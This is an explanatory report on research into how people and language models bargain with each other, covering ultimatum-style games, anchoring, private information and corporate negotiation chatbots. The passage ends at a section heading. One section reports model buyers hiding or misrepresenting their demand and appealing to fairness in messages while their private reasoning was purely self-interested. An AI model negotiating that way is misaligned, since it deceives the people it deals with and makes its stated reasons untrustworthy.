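In an experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026, Fu, Hanaki and Wang had 78 students divide points with each other or with GPT-5.4 in a short version of Rubinstein's game (*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, 2026). Students who made the first offer earned more against the model than against other students, mainly because their talks with it never broke down. Those who answered the model's offers did slightly worse than against other students, because some of them turned down an offer they could not improve on.

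### The game and its solution

In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. The first mover proposed how many points the second mover should get. If the second mover refused, he made a counteroffer. If the first mover refused that, she made a final offer. If the second mover refused the final offer, both got nothing. Players could send only numbers, unlike the business students, who could converse freely with GPT-5.

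Each refusal reduced the value of the points, with a discount factor of 0.6 for the first mover and 0.4 for the second. A 50-50 split in the second stage was worth 30 points to the first mover and 20 to the second. By the third stage, the same split was worth 18 and 8. Each student earned a bonus of 40 yen per point from one randomly chosen round.

Suppose both players care only about their own points and each knows this about the other. Working backwards gives the solution. In the third stage, the second mover would accept even zero, because refusing also gets him nothing. The first mover would therefore keep all 100 points, which by then are worth 36 to her. In the second stage, she would refuse anything worth less than 36, so the second mover would offer her 60 points (0.6 × 60 = 36) and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to him, so in the first stage he would accept 16,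 and she would offer him that and keep 84.

Fu and colleagues put 26 students in each of three treatments and drew their roles at random in every round. In the first treatment, the students bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive its points.

In the third treatment, students also faced GPT-5.4, but there was a 50% chance that a student's bonus would depend on the points the model had won from another student. Points that a student gave up to the model could therefore earn money for another student. The instructions were not explicit about this, but 24 of the 26 students said afterwards that they had known it.

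The model received the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible, with no advice on strategy. Its memory covered the earlier stages of a round but not previous rounds.

### When a student made the first offer

| Average result for the students | Against students | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, whose points could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
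| Earnings as first mover | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Earnings as second mover | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Acceptance of first offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Students offered the model less than they offered each other, but more than twice what the backward solution prescribes. Only one student offered 16, and only one offered less. Students often proposed even splits to each other, in 27 of 130 first offers, and proposed 9 to the model in the second treatment. Offers fell by about a point per round, so the students may have been learning how strong the first mover's position was.

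First movers earned about 5 points more against GPT-5.4 than against other students, mostly because no round failed when a student made the first offer to the model. Between students, 11 of the 130 rounds ended with nothing for either side. Counting only the rounds that ended in a deal, first movers earned about 56.1 points against other students, almost the same as against GPT-5.4, so the smaller offers explain little of the difference.

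The smaller offers gave first movers a larger share of what the two sides earned in a deal, 62.4% instead of 57.5%. But the model refused 20 of the 130 offers in the second treatment, and the students lost points each time. It usually countered by offering the student 60, as in the backward solution, and a student who accepted got the equivalent of 36. When students refused each other's first offers, 11 of the 15 rounds ended without a deal.

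GPT-5.4 accepted about 83% of offers below 50 in the second treatment. Fu and colleagues later presented it with every offer from 0 to 100, a hundred times each, to find out how little a first mover could offer. The last column of the next table is calculated from those results, assuming that after refusing, the model offers 60 and the student accepts.

| First offer to GPT-5.4 | Acceptance rate | First mover's expected earnings |
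|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |

An offer in the mid-thirties would therefore have earned a student about 61 points. The students' average offer of 38.2 was close to the best one, but individual offers varied a lot. Some students offered half the points or more, and others offered so little that the model refused. In these later runs, the model also had to explain its decisions, which may have changed them somewhat.

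The model's refusals also lost it points. When it turned down 30 points and proposed to keep 40, those 40 were worth only 16. A purely self-interested player would have accepted the 30. A person who assumes a machine will take any small gain can therefore lose points by offering it too little.

### When GPT-5.4 made the first offer

The model offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 first offers. When Fu and colleagues later asked it to make an offer and explain it, it offered 40 about 75% of the time and 16 about 10% of the time. One typical explanation was that the second mover should accept at least 17, because even all 100 points in the third stage would be worth only 16 to him, and that offering 40 would make accepting attractive. This reasoning skips the second stage, in which he makes the offer and could in principle get more. Its result of 16 matches the correct solution only because of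 the discount factors in this game.

A second mover cannot gain by refusing 40 points, because even all 100 points in the second stage would be worth only 40 to him. Yet in the second treatment students refused 18 of the model's 130 first offers, and they averaged about 15 points in those rounds. These refusals kept second movers' average earnings against the model below 40, at 36.7. Second movers earned 38.0 against other students, but the difference disappears when the statistical comparison accounts for the students' backgrounds.

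Anger does not seem to explain why students refused the model's offers. Those who faced GPT-5.4 reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced other students, and fewer said they had punished unfair offers. The students facing the model may have needed practice. In the later rounds, they accepted nearly all of its unequal offers, and students facing each other were now more likely to refuse such offers.

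When the model's points could go to another student, students accepted nearly all of its unequal offers. Refusing could now cost the other student money, although 15 of the 26 said the rule had little effect on their decisions. Students' own offers to the model did not rise, perhaps because those who moved first were thinking mostly about what it would accept.

Concern for another student also raised the second movers' own average earnings, to 40.2, because 40 points was a good offer in this game. The same concern could hurt a customer who gets a bad offer from a company's software, for example if the software mentions a salesperson whose commission depends on the deal.

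### Whether making the first offer helps against an AI

Against GPT-5.4, students earned about 20 points more as first movers than as second movers. That gap overstates the value of moving first, because the first mover was also more patient and had the last word.

The backward solution gives a rough idea of how much these advantages matter. If the game ended after two stages, the second mover could get up to 40 by refusing, so the first mover would offer 40 and keep 60 instead of 84. If the game kept its three stages but the discount factors were swapped, she would offer 36 and keep 64. Fu and colleagues used only one pair of discount factors, so their results cannot show how a less patient person would do when making the first offer.

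*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a set of economic games for testing language models, varied each side's discount factor separately. It also included games between people and models from 2024 and early 2025. After adjustment for the rules of each game, people who moved first in alternating offers earned 6.6 points more than the reference model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did in the same role, which was better than any of the 13 models. People who moved second earned 17.1 points less than the reference model, which was worse than any of the models.

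Shapira and colleagues think anchoring may be the reason. The correlation between the first offer and the model's final payoff was 0.63 when a model made that offer to a person, but 0.18 when a person made it to a model. But if people often accept the model's first offer, the correlation would be high even without anchoring, because the first offer would also be the final deal.

In another of their games, a seller and a buyer took turns naming a price, the seller always went first, and delay cost nothing. People did worse than every model in both roles, and they were furthest behind as sellers, 26.6 points below the reference model, even though they made the first offer. The advantage of the first offer in the other game may therefore depend partly on the cost of delay, which gives the second mover a reason to accept quickly.

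The Osaka experiment also did not use GPT-5.4's full capabilities. Fu and colleagues left its reasoning setting at the default, which is "none" according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, so the model answered without first generating reasoning. A company could turn reasoning on or give the model detailed bargaining instructions.

Models that reason before answering may bargain closer to theory. *Information Bargaining* (2025) reports correlations between bargaining results and theoretical solutions of 0.89 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.85 for DeepSeek's reasoning model. The results therefore tended to rise and fall with the predictions, but the amounts could still have differed.

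If GPT-5.4 had followed the backward solution exactly, a student who moved first could have offered 17 points and kept 83, while a student who moved second would have been offered 16. Better reasoning by the model could therefore help a student who moves first and hurt one who moves second. But a model that also predicted how people behave might offer more than 16, because people often refuse very unequal splits even when refusing costs them money.

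Memory could matter too, because over ten rounds a student could learn that the model nearly always offers 40 and usually accepts offers in the high thirties. The model had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not learn which students would accept 30. A company that kept records of earlier negotiations could give its software that information.

### Cautious offers from language models

GPT-5.4's habit of offering 40 fits an earlier finding that language models tend to make offers others will readily accept. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind researchers, compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024. The researchers also tested Bayesian agents, programs they wrote for this game.

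Groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. If one player valued blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, both would gain if the first gave the second a blue chip for a green one. Each player could propose three trades. If both of the other players accepted a proposal, the computer randomly picked one of them to make the trade.

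The Bayesian agents started with every value the other players might have and discarded those that did not fit the players' decisions. They then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. In the games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42–45% and the Bayesian agents 74–80%.

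People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to propose trading one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed more trades that would lose them money than people did. Other models usually accepted these offers. Even when both sides gained from a generous trade, the model that proposed it could give up chips it needed for a better deal later.

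The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. The agents still did best, partly because a refusal in this game only used up a turn. In Osaka, the first refusal cut the value of each point by 40% for one player and 60% for the other, so repeated greedy offers would have reduced payoffs much more.

Every group contained only people or only one kind of program, so the results cannot show how much a person could win from a generous model, or whether the Bayesian agents would have beaten people. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have made the language models cautious. They expect that people who notice this caution may bargain harder.

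### How people treat a counterpart they know to be AI

The Osaka students offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other, although the model also refused low offers. Labeling a player as an AI can therefore be enough to affect what that player gets. The students may have expected the model to accept less, or they may have cared less about being fair to it.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested this with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and none of them knew how the others saw them. Any difference in treatment therefore came from the labels, not from how an AI plays.

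In groups where some players were shown as AI and others as human, those shown as AI earned about £0.73 per round and those shown as human about £0.88, a gap of about 18%. Players shown as AI were in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for those shown as human. Being left out of agreements accounted for 29% of the gap, and worse terms within agreements accounted for the rest. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

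First offers showed the same pattern. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, they offered an average of 3.33 points to the "Human" and 2.39 to the "AI", about 28% less. The Osaka students offered GPT-5.4 only about 8% less than they offered each other. One possible reason for the larger gap is that a player in a group of three can favour one opponent or leave one out of the deal.

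Some players read that the AI was acting for a person who had delegated the decisions to it. The earnings gap was £0.148 in this version and £0.160 when the AI was described as independent, though the study could not quite rule out a modest difference. Likewise, the Osaka students did not offer more when the model's points could go to another person. Knowing that an AI represents someone may do more to make people accept its offers than to make them offer it more. A person who sends an AI agent to negotiate could therefore get worse offers than by negotiating in person.

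Studies disagree about how people respond to offers from an AI. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks in which people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from people. The Osaka students accepted unequal offers from the AI and from people at almost the same rate. They could not gain by refusing and had ten rounds to discover this, which may partly explain the difference between the studies.

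People may also trust an AI's offer too much. In another study that Fu and colleagues cite, Shen and Jin (2024) asked people to imagine negotiating as consumers. Participants adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. This was especially true of participants from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. But an AI's offer can be based on very little information. GPT-5.4 had only the rules of the game when it made its first offers in Osaka, and it offered almost every student the same 40 points.

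## Opening offers and private information between language models

When a student bargains with GPT-5.4, the result depends on both of them, and the student may still be learning the game. Researchers can avoid this by having language models bargain with each other. They can run thousands of negotiations, change one instruction or fact at a time, and often read the reasoning behind each offer. In these experiments, sellers who opened high usually got higher prices, but sometimes a first offer predicted the final deal only because it revealed true information. Models often failed to profit from knowing what the other side wanted, although some strong models gained a lot from learning the other side's limit.

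### Sellers told to open high

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from an online marketplace. Each model had a target price, and the talks could last up to 20 turns. In the first version, neither side got advice about opening offers. In the second, the researchers told the seller to start above its target, without naming a figure. In the third, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They ran each version 322 times for each pair.

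One item was an apartment with a seller's target of $2,550 and a buyer's target of $1,530. The table uses those targets to convert the average scores across all items into approximate prices.

| Model on both sides | No advice | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2,270 | $2,540 | $2,490 |
| GPT-4 | $2,100 | $2,490 | $2,390 |
| Llama 3 | $1,940 | $2,390 | $2,260 |
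| Qwen2.5 | $2,230 | $2,520 | $2,380 |

The instruction to open high raised the price with all four models. Buyers who received a warning recovered only between a sixth and a half of what the tactic had cost them.

The models also filled in a satisfaction questionnaire after each negotiation. Takenami and colleagues examined 50 cases with GPT-4o on both sides. In 32 of them, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening, even though prices were higher. A likely reason is that the seller had come down from an inflated price, which looked like a success for the buyer. A buying agent that reports being satisfied may therefore have overpaid.

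The higher opening offer may not explain the whole effect. In one negotiation over the apartment, the seller without advice opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150. The seller told to open high asked for $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 and the final price by $300, so the instruction may also have made the seller firmer later.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which set the seller's opening price in advance in AgoraBench, the paper's set of simulated markets. The seller offered a camera at $550 or $520, or waited for the buyer to name a price. The buyers were three older Google models.

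| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

When the seller opened $30 lower, the two Pro models paid about $12 and $15 less. That is close to half the difference, as expected if deals tended to land midway between the two sides' first offers. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid only about $5 less, so the opening offer influenced it less, but it still paid the most in every version.

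The two Pro models got their best prices when they made the first offer, while Flash got its worst. Flash may have opened too high, as travellers in Namibia did when they named a taxi fare.

Small models also undermined their own offers. In one AgoraBench negotiation, GPT-4o mini offered $480 as the buyer, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, before returning to $480 and closing the deal. A seller who sees this has little reason to believe that any of the buyer's offers is the most it will pay.

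### When the first offer reveals something

A first offer can predict the final deal without influencing it. The clearest example comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, in which Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller considers both equally likely. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment.

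In the main experiment, each of nine models bargained against a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in all. The correlation between the opening quantity and the final one was 0.91 when the buyer opened and 0.16 when the seller did. At first sight, the buyer's opening seems to anchor the outcome extremely strongly and the seller's only weakly.

But the opening offer and the final quantity both depended on the buyer's demand. Buyers with high demand opened at about 78 units on average and ended at about 74, while those with low demand opened and ended at about 42. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, whether demand was high or low has a correlation of about 0.91 with the final quantity. The whole headline figure could therefore arise even if opening offers only reflected the buyer's demand and influenced no one.

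Sellers did not know the buyer's demand, so they opened at about 60 units on average. The quantity then rose if demand was high and fell if it was low. The opening could not predict which would happen, so the overall correlation was low.

It is fairer to compare negotiations in which the buyer had the same demand.

| Who opened, and the buyer's demand | Opening and final quantity | Opening and final payment |
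|---|---|---|
| Buyer, all negotiations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Buyer, high demand | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Buyer, low demand | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Seller, all negotiations | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Seller, high demand | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Seller, low demand | 0.27 | 0.48 |

With demand held constant, the seller's opening quantity predicted the final quantity about as well as the buyer's did. Anchoring may explain some of the remaining correlation between opening offers and final terms, especially for payments. But the nine models also differ, and one that opens with an ambitious price may also concede slowly. Only an experiment that sets the opening number at random, as de Haan and Linde did with people, can separate anchoring from differences between models.

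Liang and Xu did control who opened, and it made little difference. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they went first and 52.8% when they went second. The discount factors in the instructions mattered much more. Buyers got about 71% when they were much more patient than the seller, and about 40% when they were much less patient. Theory predicts roughly 91% and 13%, so the models split the surplus more evenly than predicted, as the students in Osaka and GPT-5.4 did.

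### Car deals that followed the first price

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to suspect anchoring. In this Salesforce study, two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, had to agree on ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random, so a seller might care a great deal about price in one negotiation and mostly about the delivery date in another.

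In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price that either side proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. If the opening had mainly revealed the opener's priorities, as it revealed the buyer's demand in the supply-chain game, the final price should have followed those priorities too. Anchoring is the more natural explanation here, but it is still unproven because the researchers did not set the opening prices themselves.

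The models also missed chances to trade concessions. When the two sides wanted different options, buyers got their preferred car model, interior, warranty or service plan in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers did not charge more in return. When a seller gave up the car model or interior it wanted, the average final price was within $1,000 of the average in deals where the buyer gave way.

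On average, price made up only 17% of what buyers cared about, so these free concessions were worth more to them than a modest discount. A person facing a seller like this might benefit from asking for better terms as well as a lower price. A company could prevent that by fixing the terms in advance.

### Knowing the other side's priorities

Cosentino and colleagues also gave some of the models a list of what the other side wanted, with each item ranked as critical, important or flexible. The list came with advice to use the other side's critical items as leverage and to concede nothing without getting something in return. They ran 100 negotiations for each version. A score of 0 means a side did no better than its walk-away point, and 1 means it got everything it wanted.

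| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer and clearly did not help the seller, whose small loss could have been due to chance. DeepSeek-R1, another open reasoning model, gave nearly the same result, with buyers gaining 0.070 and sellers losing 0.016.

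The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer's average with Qwen3 is about 0.57 when neither side is informed and 0.56 when only the seller is, so the buyer's gain disappears. The seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31. With DeepSeek-R1, failures did not increase, and buyers still came out ahead.

Across all the negotiations, informed models described the other side's main wishes accurately. In one, the informed buyer noted in its reasoning before the first offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan, and cared little about the trade-in value. But when informed models moved towards the other side's wishes, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which compares three levels of disclosure in simulated trade, bargaining and auctions, calls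 the difference between the opportunities that agents identify and the results they reach the "realization gap".

Cosentino and colleagues tried to close the gap by making both models write down a trade before each offer, naming one thing to give and one to demand. Each trade made sense on its own, but the two sides' trades conflicted. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. When both sides were informed, the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

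Some of this generosity probably comes from the instructions. The researchers told the models that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. They also set the walk-away point at the worst contract the rules allowed, so a seller had almost no reason to refuse an offer. A company would probably give its software stricter limits.

### Knowing the other side's limit

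A different kind of information was much more useful to some models. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on TERMS-Bench, in which each model bargains over a single price with a scripted counterpart. The counterpart has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and an attitude that ranges from conciliatory to aggressive. Another language model puts the counterpart's moves into words but cannot change them. Because the researchers know the script, they can calculate how well an ideal player would do against it.

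They then replayed the same negotiations, first giving the model the correct probabilities for the hidden facts, based on everything that had happened so far, and then the facts themselves. If a model improves after the first step, its own guesses were poor. If it improves only after the second, it was limited by not knowing the facts. Any remaining gap comes from failing to act on what it knows.

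The probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from 2026, and the ideal player. With the actual facts, Claude closed the whole gap and slightly outperformed the ideal player, whose strategy Zhang and colleagues had calculated with rounded values. For Grok 4.20, the probabilities closed 18% of the gap and the facts closed the other 82%. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, hardly improved even when it had all the facts.

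This seems to conflict with the car negotiations, but the information there was easier to use. A buyer that knows the seller would accept $8,000 can offer slightly more than that and wait. A list of priorities is useful only to a model that can plan several trades and stick to them as the offers change. The models also differed, and Cosentino and colleagues did not test the ones that did best in TERMS-Bench.

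Someone bargaining with a strong model should therefore take more care to hide their reservation price than their preferred colour or delivery date. Telling the model how urgently they need a deal is probably risky too. But the experiment revealed all the hidden facts at once, so we can't tell from it how much effect each one had.

### When it pays to hide demand

The party with private information can also try to mislead the other side. In the supply-chain game, a buyer with high demand has some reason to pretend that demand is low. A deal creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high, compared with about $960 when it is low, so a seller who knows that demand is high can ask for more.

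Suppose the two sides split the surplus evenly. An honest high-demand buyer earns $1,080. If it poses as a low-demand buyer, it gets only 40 units for $1,680, resells them for $2,400, and earns $720. Posing costs it more in lost sales than it saves on the payment.

Suppose the buyer is so impatient that it can expect only 13% of the surplus. If it is honest about its high demand, it earns about $280. If it poses as a low-demand buyer, it pays about $2,035 for 40 units and earns about $365. Under this simplified calculation, a buyer in a weak position earns more by hiding high demand.

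The models playing high-demand buyers hid their demand least when they were very impatient, which is when hiding it would have helped them most. Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify the buyers' messages and reasoning. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in an average of 17.8% of turns when both sides were patient, and 9.2% when the buyer was very impatient.

High-demand buyers told the truth about their demand, directly or indirectly, in about 48% of turns, withheld it in another 48% and made a misleading claim about it in 4%. An uninformed seller might therefore learn a lot by asking such a model about its needs.

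That may not last, since buyers running on the most capable models posed as the other type in 11.1% of turns, compared with 4.5% for the least capable. The models were less candid about their motives. In about 56% of all buyer and seller turns, the message appealed to fairness while the private reasoning was purely self-interested. Haiku's labels are only approximate, but a person should not take a model's assurance that an offer is fair as evidence that it is.

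### Models that open firmly and hold

In TERMS-Bench, almost every model reached a deal when one was possible, but the models kept very different shares of the surplus. The table shows a selection of the results, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Model | Share of the surplus | Deals reached when possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% |
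| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% |
| Simple program, concedes 30% each time | 38.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9% | 52.2% |

The simple program makes no guesses about the other side. With each new offer, it moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit. It still kept twice as much as GPT-4o mini.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five styles according to how their offers moved. Some models opened with an ambitious price and held it, some opened ambitiously and then conceded, some started near the middle, some accepted quickly, and some often refused. Each model kept its style against all six versions of the script, from candid to openly hostile. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, anchored strongly and kept the largest share in the deals it closed, but it sometimes went past its own limit in talks where no deal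 could benefit both sides. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a ByteDance model, compromised quickly and kept a 52.2% share, but stayed within its limit when no deal was possible.

The script rewards holding out. In each round, the scripted side moves part of the way towards its own limit, and in most versions it moves less if the model has just made a large concession. Suppose a scripted seller asks $100, would accept as little as $60 and closes a quarter of the remaining distance each round. Its next prices are $90, $82.50 and about $77, even if the buyer never raises its offer. The seller can walk away only after several rounds, and only if the buyer's latest offer is below $60.

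A model also cannot anchor the script in the usual sense, because the script's first price does not depend on what the model has asked for. The firm models' success is therefore mostly evidence about patience. A person can copy that patience when delay does little harm and the other side seems to be making concessions, but the same firmness would lose some deals against a counterpart that may leave early.

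Firm opening offers also worked when both negotiators were real models. Liang and Xu matched the leading models of the three companies against each other in 1,440 negotiations. Google's Gemini-3-Pro typically claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer, and kept an average of 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more often reasoned about fair splits and covering its costs, and kept 54.7% as a buyer and 43.3% as a seller.

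Refusing to concede helps a seller only if its opening price is high enough. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max hardly conceded at all as a seller, but it kept only 27.3% of the surplus because its opening price was little more than its costs.

### Whether stronger models are harder to sway

Takenami and colleagues tested whether models that reason at length before answering are better at resisting a high opening offer. They kept the seller the same and replaced the buyer with a reasoning model. The table again uses an item with the apartment's target prices.

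| Buyer | Extra cost of the high opening | Extra cost when warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $270 | $230 |
| o1 (reasoning) | $290 | $140 |
| Qwen2.5 | $290 | $140 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | $190 | $0 |

QwQ, a model built from Qwen2.5, resisted the tactic better than Qwen2.5 did, with or without a warning. OpenAI's o1 resisted better than GPT-4o only when it knew about the tactic, but it paid less than GPT-4o in every version because it bargained harder overall. In one pair of apartment negotiations, both buyers had been warned and faced the same opening offer of $2,850. GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950.

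Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 both reasoned before each turn in the car negotiations, but Qwen3's prices still followed the first number. When Liang and Xu let two copies of GPT-5.2 reason for longer, they reached deals faster but divided the surplus in much the same way. Both copies had longer to reason, so a side that reasons more than its opponent might still have an advantage.

The wording of messages could still mislead the strongest models in TERMS-Bench. In some versions of the script, the messages gave real clues about the counterpart's attitude, which should have helped. All 13 models earned less in those versions than in similar ones without clues. The loss was about 1 percentage point of the surplus for GPT-5.4 and 6 points for both Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best bargainer overall. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led the models to concede too much, and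 pressure made their play erratic.

In another version, Zhang and colleagues used real products and told the models each one's usual price, based on Amazon's price history. All 11 models in this version lost less because of how messages were worded. Hospitals also gained from knowing what others paid, but among the models this information widened the gap between good and bad bargainers, as the stronger ones tended to do better than before and the weaker ones did worse.

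Capability most clearly helps models avoid basic mistakes. In the supply-chain game, the least capable model from each company agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of deals, despite instructions to reject them. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and said this covered its costs, which were $1,350. The most capable models never agreed to such contracts when playing against copies of themselves. In the 1,440 matches between leading models of different companies, it happened three times, always with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

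Greater capability also helped among OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. The order was less predictable between companies. Qwen3-Max was among the most efficient models at finding the right quantity but was the weakest seller. In TERMS-Bench, Gemma-4-31B, a small open model from Google, kept more than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept less than its predecessor. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and general ability alone is not a safe guide to how well a new model bargains.

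### Training models to bargain

Developers can also train a model specifically for negotiation. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the selling agent learned through training to approach every buyer before choosing one. A trained opponent may therefore lack habits that a person could exploit in the general-purpose version.

Oh and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as a buyer on negotiations that people had judged to be good. They tested it against a seller running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The score combined how low the purchase price was, how far the buyer brought the seller's price down, and how closely the purchase matched the buyer's preferences.

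With a single product, training barely changed the average score, which went from 1.325 to 1.332. When the buyer could choose among several products, the average score rose from 0.986 to 1.459, and the share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 65.3% to 93.1%. If failed talks score zero, as the other results suggest, the trained model had mainly learned to reach agreement and did only slightly better in the deals it closed.

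In a second method, the researchers left the model unchanged and explained the score to it in the prompt. Buyers then estimated the seller's costs instead of just planning to sound uninterested. In one case, the model inferred from the size of a concession that the seller's cost was probably about $400, and used that estimate to judge a price of $450. GPT-5.1's score with a single product rose from 1.849 to 2.027.

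Oh and colleagues fitted the weights in the score to the judgments of 180 people, who cared about more than a low price. This makes the score closer to human preferences but easier to exploit. Suppose the seller's cost is $400 and the deal closes at $450. The buyer has won two-thirds of the possible reduction if the seller opened at $550, but five-sixths if the seller opened at $700. It scores higher in the second case, although it pays the same price.

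## Suppliers and shoppers facing a company's negotiating software

Walmart has used a chatbot to negotiate with some of its smaller suppliers since 2021. By 2023 it had reached deals with 68% of those suppliers and saved an average of 3% on the contracts, according to Gizmodo, which took the figures from Bloomberg. It is hard to tell whether the suppliers got good terms, because nearly all the published figures come from companies that use or sell the software. Experiments with people playing suppliers, retailers and shoppers suggest that people get worse terms when the software bargains competitively, and that they push back less against a price when they think an algorithm calculated it.

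### How the software sets up a negotiation

A large company usually negotiates only with its biggest suppliers, roughly the 20% that account for 80% of its spending. The others get a standard contract to accept or reject. *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a 2023 article by Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how Walmart and the shipping company Maersk began to use chatbots for these smaller contracts. Walmart's chatbot comes from the start-up Pactum.

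*This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how a buying company prepares Pactum's chatbot to negotiate with a supplier. The company first works with Pactum's negotiation specialists to list the terms it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees. It then decides how much of one term it would give up for another, and which limits the software must never cross. After that, the chatbot contacts the supplier and asks questions to find out what the supplier cares about. It then looks for the package of terms that is worth most to the buying company and still satisfies the supplier.

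The supplier's representative sees a series of choices. The chatbot may offer earlier payment in return for a discount, 60 days' written notice in place of a clause that lets the buyer end the contract at any time, or the chance to sell more products. The supplier can make counteroffers.

The early versions ran largely from a script. Van Hoek and Lacity call the outcomes deterministic, meaning that the company's rules fixed in advance how the software would respond. A supplier could not talk such a chatbot into a deal outside its limits. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, companies still set the rules before the talks start, with different limits for different regions or types of product, and anything outside them goes to the company's staff. A supplier with an unusual problem may therefore do better to ask for something outside the software's limits, since the request could then reach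 someone able to grant it.

Walmart controls most of the agenda. It decides which contracts come up, which terms are open and what the choices are. Unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the supplier can make a counteroffer, but it probably can't add a new issue without leaving the chat. The software also learns from every negotiation, while each supplier sees only its own. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* adds that AI tools can follow price trends and competitors' behaviour as they change. Price benchmarks of the kind the hospitals used would narrow this information gap.

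Negotiating several terms can still suit a small supplier better than an auction. Jacob Gorm Larsen, Maersk's head of digital procurement, told Kahn that an auction on price alone may drive out suppliers who would have given better service.

### What early payment is worth

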